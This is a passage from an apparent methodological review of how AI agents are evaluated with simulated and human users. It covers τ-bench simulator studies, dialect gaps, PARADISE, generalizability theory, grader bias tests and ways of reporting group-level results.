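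Simulators' departures from the goal were rarer but lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 points on average. In these cases, the test may count the simulator's mistake as the agent's failure. Nakash and colleagues found a similar problem in airline tasks. They had a model judge compare simulators' messages with each task's purpose, and it rated 28.12% of the messages as missing the intent. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer service benchmark, the chosen simulator made an error serious enough to affect the result in 23.9% of conversations with one of the agents.

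Model judges produced all these figures, and they can miss errors too. In phone support, a program can check whether the simulated user carried out a required action. Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations in which the simulated user had not, and in 23 of them the judge had passed it on every criterion.

Clearer instructions can remove some of a simulated user's errors. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, reports that its simulator broke the rules of the interaction on four of 50 tasks, and on none after the researchers specified the order of the customer's actions. But a simulator that follows its instructions may still not behave like a person, and testing whether it does requires people.

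### The same shop tasks with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. They first ran the benchmark's shop tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and grouped them by how often the agent succeeded (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). They then picked three tasks from each group.

People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Each person completed four tasks from written instructions and talked as they normally would, with no assigned persona. Most groups had about 40 people. Seshadri and colleagues graded the conversations with people and with simulated users using τ-bench's usual program.

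In a separate comparison on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulator:

| Simulator | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

These are averages over three runs. Sonnet 4.5 may have helped the agent by being a more capable customer, but its training data may also have included τ-bench's tasks. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

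With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average for the 18 tasks was 50.0%, so the simulator looks fairly accurate until one compares the results at each level. To do this, Seshadri and colleagues use a calibration error:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. A simulator that matches people at every level has an error of zero. The two levels with the largest differences, weighted equally, show how errors can hide in an average:

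| Level | With the simulator | With US participants | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |
| Average | 30.0% | 34.9% | 25.9 points |

The simulator was too pessimistic about the hardest tasks and too optimistic about the moderate ones. These errors mostly offset each other in the averages, which differ by only 4.9 points, but not in the calibration error, which is 25.9 points. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

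Some of this 30.8-point error comes from luck in the five simulated runs that Seshadri and colleagues used to set the levels. They put a task at 0% if the agent failed all five, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. A new set of simulated runs would probably give a result above 0% too, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the other large difference. The agent succeeded in about 68% of simulated runs across all 115 tasks, so new simulated runs of the tasks at the 60% level would tend to succeed slightly more often, which would widen the gap from the 39.0% recorded with people. But only three tasks were at that level, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

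Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with a simulator instructed to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But even if the original success rates had been exactly right, chance would have moved seven or eight tasks in a new set of five runs. Running each task many more times, and using one set of runs to set the levels and another to compare simulators with people, would largely remove this problem.

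### Differences between groups of people

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
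| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11.2-point difference between the two US groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. Differences between countries were not significant, but about 40 people per country could easily have been too few to detect a modest difference.

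Dialect may not explain the whole difference. The speakers of Standard American English were all White and the speakers of African American Vernacular English were all Black, and the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover. Sending the agent the same messages in both dialects would show how much the wording alone matters.

A benchmark with one standard simulator would not have revealed the gap, because it produces a single success rate for everyone. That rate was almost the same as the average for speakers of Standard American English, but 10.6 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Chance also adds to the calibration error, since absolute differences never cancel. A group of 40 people provides about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would have an error of four or five points, far below 20.3.

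Describing the user's background to the simulator did not reliably help. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator typical names and a city from each country outside the US. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

They also read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people to decide who had caused each failure. With the simulator, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, those shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on how it handles misunderstandings.

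However, the participants were following assigned shopping instructions. A participant who forgets to ask for the cheaper lamp fails the task as written, but a real customer who doesn't ask for it may not want it. The human success rates may therefore underestimate how well the agent serves real customers. The share of failures blamed on users also varies greatly between studies. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports 21% for human users on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

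### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They had 451 people in the US play the customer across τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The simulators were wordier and more cooperative than people. These are the results for GPT-4o:

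| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contained a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggested a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed little more than a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

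The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. A simulator can therefore produce a realistic success rate by accident if it is too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others.

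The calibration results are more encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues set each task's difficulty level from its average over all the simulators, so luck in one simulator's runs had little effect on the levels. The calibration error was 8.1 points between separate groups of people, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. By this measure, GPT-4o was nearly as close to people as the groups of people were to one another. The agent and tasks differed from those in *Lost in Simulation*, but the result suggests that the earlier study's error of 15.1 is not a fixed property of simulated users.

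Simulators were less reliable at rating the agent. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. People also disagreed with τ-bench's grading program, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. Some people may have overlooked a mistake in the database, so neither their judgments nor the program's are a perfect measure of whether the agent served the user.

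To make a simulator act more like a person, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The study tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work, but researchers would need to check it against people again.

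### Whether the simulator keeps the person's goal

A simulator can resemble people on average and still misrepresent the particular person it is playing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, test for this with 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games, designs and similar products. A language model turns each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. A simulator then uses that profile to make the same opening request to a new agent. They compare the results with real sessions at three levels:

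- Ranking: whether the simulated users' reactions put agents in the same order as real users' reactions do.
- Population: whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, for example in how often they report bugs and how their feedback changes after an error.
- Individual: whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

At the individual level, the intent score is the share of sessions in which the simulated user did not substantially change or abandon the goal. The constraint score is the share of the person's firm requirements that the simulated user kept or the finished product met. Counting requirements that the product met is generous, because a simulated user who forgets a requirement still gets credit if the agent happens to meet it.

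In one session, the real user asked several times for a payment card image in "HD 8k". The simulator's profile included this requirement, but the simulated user noted that the image was only 1920×1080 pixels, said that would do, and approved it. This concession would raise an agent's score even though the real user never made it.

Changes of goal can be harder to judge. Another user wanted a YouTube channel on a topic that few others covered, and chose alternate history from an agent's suggestions. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. The simulator received full marks for keeping the goal in two earlier sets of tests, but Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' judge classed the change as major. However, the person had not settled on a topic at the start, and might have chosen differently with another agent. When a goal forms during the work, a record of one session can't show what the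 same person would have wanted in another.

To check their tests, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into simulators, such as changing the goal, removing the requirements, or making the simulator approve broken work or favour one agent. Their tests detected all ten faults, whereas three earlier sets of tests detected five or six. The researchers designed both the faults and the tests, so the perfect result probably overstates how well their tests work. In addition, a fault only had to lower one of a set's scores reliably over many sessions to count as detected.

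The tests are much weaker at identifying individual bad sessions. When the profile was missing requirements, the unspoiled session scored higher on constraints in 60% of matched pairs, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. For faults that affect individual sessions, a threshold on the best-performing score that let through 10% of spoiled sessions kept only 17% of unspoiled ones. Researchers could use such tests to reject a faulty simulator, but not to filter out its individual bad sessions.

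A simulated user that sounds human still needs these checks. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, asked four annotators to pick the real user from pairs of conversations. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But an annotator cannot tell from a plausible conversation whether the original user would have rejected the result.

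### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

Developers often need to know only which of several agents is best. If a simulator raised every agent's success rate by ten points, their ranking would stay the same and the error wouldn't matter for this purpose.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by having six simulators rank nine agents and comparing each ranking with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the ranking score also reflects how well the simulator reproduced the distances between agents. One of the simulators comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier study that compares simulated and real users in maths tutoring and document writing.

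| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator that ranked agents best was not the most faithful to people, either as a group or individually. Its ranking of the nine agents had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67 with the ranking from real sessions, compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5. It put six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, while Sonnet 5 got ten wrong and guessing would get about 18 wrong.

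Even these results may be optimistic. A model judge inferred the real users' satisfaction from their messages; the users did not rank the agents themselves. The same judge also scored the simulated users, so its biases could make the two rankings look more alike.

*EIBench* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, but it tests conversations about managing emotions, not agents that use tools. People compared models in pairs, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with another's. Spearman and Kendall correlations are on different scales, so these figures don't show that *EIBench*'s simulators are better. Each simulator gave higher scores to its own model, and the two models that people ranked highest were in the middle of both simulators' rankings.

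Agreement among simulators is weaker evidence than agreement between simulators and real people. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps, varied the model behind the simulated user and found that one agent's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2.2 points. The scores depended little on the choice of model, but the simulators may all share habits that people lack, such as answering every question patiently.

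Those habits can change a ranking if they help some agents more than others. Suppose one booking agent always asks about layovers and another never does. If the simulated user says in its opening message that it dislikes long layovers, both agents book the right flight and tie. But with travellers who leave this out, only the agent that asks will succeed. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a real case where two agents had to deliver a logo and banner. One produced the image files and the other only wrote prompts for an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

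*Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* can't show how often this happens in customer service, because people used only one agent in each study. A direct test would have the same people and simulators work with several agents on the same tasks.

Until there is such evidence, simulators are most useful for broad comparisons and for finding faults to investigate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using them to compare agents widely, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. Researchers should report whether the agents ranked in the same order with people as with simulators. Claims about how often an agent will succeed for real users, how satisfied they will be, or which groups it serves worse need evidence from those users.

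Developers should also examine the failures a simulator finds before acting on them. Some happen because the simulator strays from its goal. Others may be real but less common with people, who succeeded in nearly a third of their attempts at tasks where the simulator had failed every time.

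## Whether a score carries over to other users, tasks and agents

Tests with real users show how well an agent served those users, but a company choosing an agent usually wants to know how it will serve other people with other requests. Builders of telephone information services had the same problem in the 1990s, and one group tried to solve it with a method meant to work for any system.

### One measure for every dialogue system

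*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) illustrates its method with two automated train timetable services. Agent A checks each detail with a separate question. Agent B includes its guess in the next question and relies on the caller to object if the guess is wrong. The same request for an evening train took 23 utterances with A and 10 with B. If A gets more details right but B is quicker, which agent is better depends on how much callers care about accuracy and speed.

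The method begins with a list of the facts that the user and agent must exchange, here the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. Researchers compare the values from each call with an answer key, then use kappa to correct for matches that would occur by chance. They estimate the chance of a match from how often each value occurs in the key. In Walker and colleagues' invented data, agent A got 79.5% of values right and agent B got 59%. Chance alone would give 7.9%, so the kappas are 0.78 and 0.56.

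This correction makes different tasks easier to compare. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.73 when it chooses among four equally likely cities, but 0.60 when it chooses between morning and evening. Kappa doesn't adjust for other things that make a task hard, such as a noisy line. It also counts every correct answer equally, and Walker and colleagues admit that an agent gets no credit for suggesting an express train over a local one.

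The method then counts costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings. To weigh success against cost, it uses regression to find the combination that best predicts users' satisfaction ratings. For 16 invented users, the result was

performance = 0.40 × N(kappa) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

N(x) is the number of standard deviations by which x exceeds the sample average. The final formula omits the total number of utterances, partly because long calls nearly always had many repairs. Agent B scored higher than Agent A (0.44 against −0.44) despite its lower accuracy, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

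Users therefore decide how to trade accuracy against speed, which seems fairer than leaving it to the researcher. But the weights also reflect whatever users overlook, including the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Because N compares each call with the sample average, adding a third agent to the test would also change the scores of the other two.

### Whether the weights carried over

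Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from call records without asking users. That works only if the weights also hold for other systems and users, which Walker and colleagues warned against assuming. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) tested this in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, using data from three systems. They fitted models to some of the dialogues and tried them on others, across different systems, experimental conditions and user populations. They concluded that the models generalised well across the three systems and called them a first approximation to a general model.

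Later results were less encouraging. In *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006) applied the method to a physics tutor. One group of students heard a recorded human voice and another heard a synthetic one.

| Model fitted to | Variance in satisfaction explained there | Model tested on | Variance explained there |
|---|---|---|---|
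| 28 students, recorded voice | 27.4% | 29 students, synthetic voice | 0.1% |
| 29 students, synthetic voice | 6.8% | 28 students, recorded voice | 1.8% |
| Half of the synthetic-voice group | 68.5% | The other half | 22.7% |

The last row suggests overfitting. The researchers had 25 possible predictors and only about 15 students in each half, so some predictors would have matched the ratings by luck. Satisfaction may also have been a poor target, since a tutor's job is to teach. A model of students' final test scores did much better, explaining 55.6% of the variance in the recorded-voice group and 63.6% in the other. But that model used their scores on a test taken before the lessons, which would help predict the final score with almost any tutor.

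Forbes-Riley and Litman add that some earlier applications, including work by Walker and others in 2000, also predicted poorly when moved between systems. That makes the favourable conclusion from the same year harder to rely on. In *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, Möller (2005) found that changing either the user group or the system's configuration significantly affected the predictions.

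The formula can also change while the service stays nearly the same. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) reports two experiments with a weather service in which a hidden person interpreted users' speech. That person also managed the conversation in the first experiment, but a program managed it in the second. The two performance formulas had no predictor in common. The strongest predictor in the first was how often the service said it had no data, which made no significant difference in the second.

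A score also depends on who the users are. Eskenazi and Zhao (2020), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents*, cite evidence that paid test users accept information they don't want because getting the right answer would take longer. Weights fitted to such users would probably put too much value on speed. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, applied the method to calls with human librarians and found that success and cost alone did not predict satisfaction well. Including how often the speakers overlapped while chatting about other things improved the prediction, perhaps because it reflected rapport.

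PARADISE's separate measurements of success and cost are still useful for today's agents, but anyone who reuses its weights should collect enough new ratings to check that the weights still hold.

### How many users and tasks a ranking needs

People who used PARADISE found out whether a score carried over by trying it somewhere else. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate this from the original test. The method divides the variance in scores among its sources, then calculates how reliable the average score would be with a different number of users or tasks. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed the theory for educational and psychological tests, and Robert Brennan later extended it.

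Suppose every agent attempts every task for every user, which is called a crossed design. The reliability of a comparison between agents is

coefficient = A ÷ (A + AU/nu + AT/nt + R/(nu × nt))

- A is the variance in the agents' true average scores, over all the users and tasks of interest.
- AU is the variance that arises because some agents suit some users better than others.
- AT is the same for tasks.
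- R is everything else, including luck and agents that do unusually well or badly for one user on one task.
- nu and nt are the numbers of users and tasks in the test.

Some users and tasks are harder for every agent. This does not affect the comparison between agents, because they all face the same users and tasks.

A coefficient of 1 would mean that all the observed differences between agents are real. The examples below use invented values: A = 0.02, AU = 0.01, AT = 0.04 and R = 0.15.

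| Users | Tasks | Runs per agent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.95 |

With one user, no number of tasks can raise the coefficient above 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce AU. A benchmark with one fixed wording for each task, or one standard simulated user, has this problem. If scores follow a normal distribution, a test with one user and 100 tasks would rank about one in five pairs of agents in the wrong order. With 20 users, that falls to about one in 14.

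Agents in this example vary more across tasks than across users, so with 100 runs per agent, five users and 20 tasks give a better result than 20 users and five tasks. Researchers can estimate the variances in a small pilot study before choosing how many users and tasks to include.

Chong and colleagues' airline tests show that AU can be large in practice. An analysis of variance on the average progress of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo with the simulated expert and non-expert gives estimates of about zero for A and 0.029 for AU, which includes any remaining noise. The agents' overall averages differ no more than expected from how their results changed between the two users. This analysis covers only three of the six models, chosen here because they contrast, and very few tasks, so the estimates wouldn't hold for agents in general.

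A claim about one agent's success rate needs more evidence than a ranking does, because a difficult set of users lowers the success rate but affects every agent in a ranking equally. If differences in difficulty between users add another 0.01 of variance, an estimate of the success rate from one user and 100 tasks will typically be wrong by about 15 percentage points. With 20 users, the typical error falls to about four points.

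The calculation also assumes that the users and tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. A study of 20 engineers from one office may give a coefficient of 0.95 for engineers like them but little evidence about retired people. Twenty simulated users that share a model's tendencies provide less information than 20 people would. And when everyone brings their own project, as in Chen, Malhotra and colleagues' study of coding agents, researchers can't tell whether a low score came from the user or the task. Giving people a few shared tasks alongside their own would help separate the two.

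### Equal fidelity should earn equal scores

Testing more users makes a score more precise, but it cannot correct a grader that treats groups differently. Suppose a program checks that the name on a ticket matches the name on the user's account. A woman whose account has her old surname needs the ticket in her passport name, so the program fails an agent that books it correctly.

Measurement invariance is the requirement that equal fidelity earns equal scores in every group:

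P(score | fidelity, group) = P(score | fidelity)

When a single item, such as a task, a line in a rubric or an answer in the key, breaks this rule, test designers call it differential item functioning. A model judge could also break the rule. If it rates standard English as clearer, it may mark down an agent that wrote a letter in the dialect its user wanted.

A difference in average scores between groups of users isn't enough to show bias, since an agent may really serve one group worse. Testing for bias requires comparing the groups' scores on runs with the same fidelity. In this invented example, researchers have used the users' own records, agreed before the work, to establish whether each outcome was what the user wanted.

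| Outcome | Group 1: passed by the grader | Group 2: passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Not what the user wanted | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All runs | 78 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The grader reports a gap of 26 points. The agent actually served group 2 worse by 20 points, and the grader added the other six by rejecting more of that group's good outcomes.

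The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method for finding such items, combines the rows into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(a × d ÷ n) ÷ Σ(b × c ÷ n)

In each row of matched runs, a and b are group 1's passes and failures, c and d are group 2's, and n is the total number of runs. A fair grader's ratio would be close to 1. Here it is 3, so at the same level of fidelity, group 1's odds of passing are three times group 2's. The rows still need checking separately because all of the bias is in the good outcomes, which a combined figure can hide.

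Schools rarely have an independent record of what a pupil knows, so test designers usually match people on their total test score. That works when only a few items are unfair. If a judge marks down one group's dialect on every item, the total is biased too, and matching on it hides the bias. Agent evaluators can do better when users have recorded their conditions in advance, as Lahiri's method allows.

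Ratings raise the same difficulty. Hajdinjak and Mihelič discuss earlier criticism that people may interpret the questions in PARADISE's eight-question satisfaction survey differently, and that adding up the answers makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Two equally satisfied travellers may give different ratings, one four stars and the other five. Having everyone rate the same few recorded runs would show how differently they use the scale, provided they want the same outcome from those runs.

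Graders should treat all agents equally, just as they should treat all users equally. They should not favour their own models, which the simulated users in *EIBench* did. To test a judge for this bias, researchers can compare the scores it gives to runs by different agents that people have rated equally good.

### Comparing what different people gain

Even a fair grader leaves the question of how to compare a cheap flight for one person with a cheap flight for another. A common approach is to rescale each result between what the user would have had without the agent and the best result available:

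rescaled score = (result − default) ÷ (best − default)

This generalises the surplus formula Liu used for negotiations. A score of 0 means the agent made no difference, and 1 means the outcome could not have been better.

Suppose Ana would pay up to £300 for a flight, and the cheapest suitable ticket costs £220. Her agent buys one for £240, which saves her £60 of a possible £80, so it scores 0.75. Ben has to travel tomorrow and would pay up to £1,000. The cheapest suitable ticket costs £600, and his agent buys one for £800. This saves him £200 of a possible £400, so his agent scores 0.5.

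The scores show that Ana's agent came closer to the best it could do, but they don't measure the amounts of money involved. Ben gained more than three times as much as Ana, and he also missed out on more because of his agent's shortcomings, £200 compared with her £20. A developer who ranked failures by rescaled score would give equal weight to missing half of a £10 saving and missing half of a £400 one.

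The same result also scores lower for a user with a better default. If Cara would have found a £250 ticket herself, the £240 ticket that earned Ana's agent 0.75 earns hers only 0.33. People with poor alternatives will therefore tend to look well served. Sharp and colleagues expect such people to depend more on agents, so a study of inequality that used only rescaled scores could miss the people it is most important to find. Scores also become unstable when there is little to gain. If Dan would have paid £221 and the best price is £220, an agent that pays £224 scores −3 for costing him £3 more than his default.

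Using pounds instead of rescaled scores doesn't settle how to compare users, because £60 may mean more to Ana than £200 does to Ben. Economists have long disputed whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, and any formula based on their separate choices still requires a judgement about how the two compare. Evaluators can at least publish the unscaled gains and losses next to the rescaled ones. The unscaled losses are usually more useful for deciding which failures to fix first.

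### Separating the user from the agent

Comparisons between agents also go wrong when different people use the agents. In this invented example, both agents receive each person's instruction, and the figures are success rates over many runs.

| Instruction | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 80% | 85% |
| Ben's | 50% | 75% |

If Ana uses only X and Ben uses only Y, X seems better by five points. In the full table, Y is better for both of them, by five points for Ana and 25 for Ben. Ana's instruction works better than Ben's with either agent, but the difference is 30 points with X and only 10 with Y. Most of her advantage depends on using an agent that needs careful instructions. Machine fluency is therefore partly a property of the user-agent pair, and a score measured with one agent may not apply to another.

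Reusing written instructions like this takes little work and keeps the user's contribution the same. It works less well for conversations. Ben's opening message can go to both agents, but if Y asks him about layovers and X asks about his budget, his answer to Y doesn't answer X's question. Researchers then need either Ben to talk to both agents or a simulated user, who may not answer as he would.

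Ben will also learn. After Y asks about layovers, he may mention them in his first message to X, and X will look better than it would have with a new user. Having half of the users start with each agent cancels out this effect if people learn equally from both agents, but not if they learn more from Y's questions than from X's. Comparing only each person's first attempt avoids the problem, but it needs more people and doesn't measure how well an agent works once its users know it.

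How users learn to work with an agent is also worth measuring. In Jahani and colleagues' image study, testing the new model only with saved prompts would have missed about half of the improvement. A fuller study would save users' first instructions and run them on every agent, then let separate groups practise with one agent each. The saved instructions would show what changes on the day a company switches agents, and the groups' results after practice would show what its users can expect later.

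### Who answers for a poor instruction

Evaluators disagree about whether an agent should lose points when Ben's short instruction leads to the wrong flight. Some think it should lose points only for missing what a competent reader could have worked out. Otherwise its score depends on how well its users write, and a developer could raise the score by recruiting users who write better. Huang, Wang and colleagues took roughly this position when they excluded unexpressed preferences from *EverydayBench*.

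The opposing view judges an agent by what the user ends up with. Eskenazi and Zhao complain that much research assesses what an agent produces and not what the user gets from the conversation. They suggest that an agent that opens by asking how it can help should end by asking whether it has helped. If failures that began with a vague instruction are not counted against the agent, developers have little reason to build agents that ask good questions, and the results don't show how well agents serve people who write poorly.

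Both sides have a point, but an agent that can ask questions shouldn't be held to the standard of a reader who can't. In the flight example, the best choice scored 1.0 with full knowledge of the traveller and 0.8 without asking. Suppose a question always gets a correct answer but takes 0.1 off the score because it burdens the user. An agent that asks first then scores 0.9. An agent that books the flight with the one-hour layover without asking scores 0.1 less, and it is reasonable to hold the agent responsible for that difference. The agent couldn't have avoided losing the other 0.1, since that is the burden of the question itself. If a question took off 0.25, asking would score only 0.75, so the agent would be right not to ask and should lose no points.

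This standard needs an estimate of how much of a burden questions are to each user, and people who write short instructions may least want to answer them. It also leaves some hard cases. A user who gives a false answer has misled the agent, but perhaps the agent misled the user first by wording its question badly.

Whether to count the remaining loss should depend on what the score is for. It is sensible to leave it out when comparing two models' ability to read instructions. A hospital choosing an assistant for its patients should count it in full, because a patient who describes her symptoms badly still needs the right appointment. Counting the loss need not imply that anyone is to blame.

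### The average, the worst-served group and the spread

Suppose three equally large groups use three agents, with these invented success rates:

| Agent | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 30 points |
| Q | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
| R | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

P has the best average for this mixture of users, but Q has the better average if more than 40% of a company's customers belong to group 3. Recalculating the average for a new population requires the results for each group, not just the published average, and it works only if the groups capture what makes that population's members different.

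An accurate average may not predict the result for an individual user. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes did lower-quality work. In another trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools. A manager who expected the 15% average gain from experienced staff would have been wrong in both cases, though newer tools may have changed these figures.

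Reporting the score for the worst-served group protects people whose poor results are hidden by the average. Lobentanzer also describes a Korean study of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations for colon cancer strictly matched the doctors' in 48.9% of all cases, but in only about 20% for patients aged 70 and older. A match doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and differences in local guidelines and insurance rules explain some of the disagreement. Still, a hospital with many elderly patients would want to know the lower figure.

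When researchers compare several groups, the lowest score is the one most likely to reflect bad luck. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time for everyone, and researchers test ten groups with 40 runs each, the lowest group will score about 59% on average. With 400 runs each, it will score about 66%. Researchers should therefore choose the groups in advance, report the uncertainty for each and retest the lowest one before concluding that the agent serves that group badly.

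The more success rates vary between users, the less one person can rely on another's experience. This spread needs a similar correction for luck. Suppose 50 users each make 20 requests, the average success rate is 70%, and users' own rates have a standard deviation of 13 points. If every user had the same underlying rate, chance would still produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance and taking the square root leaves a real spread of about eight points. The all-success rate from Park and colleagues' phone tests includes no such correction.

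A small spread isn't necessarily good, since R treats all groups equally but doesn't serve any of them well. The spread can also grow because an agent improved for some users without getting worse for any. If P had started at 50% for all three groups, few people would want to undo its progress to close the gap. The spread is most useful when reported with the average and each group's results, so that readers can see whether a gap opened because one group gained or another lost.
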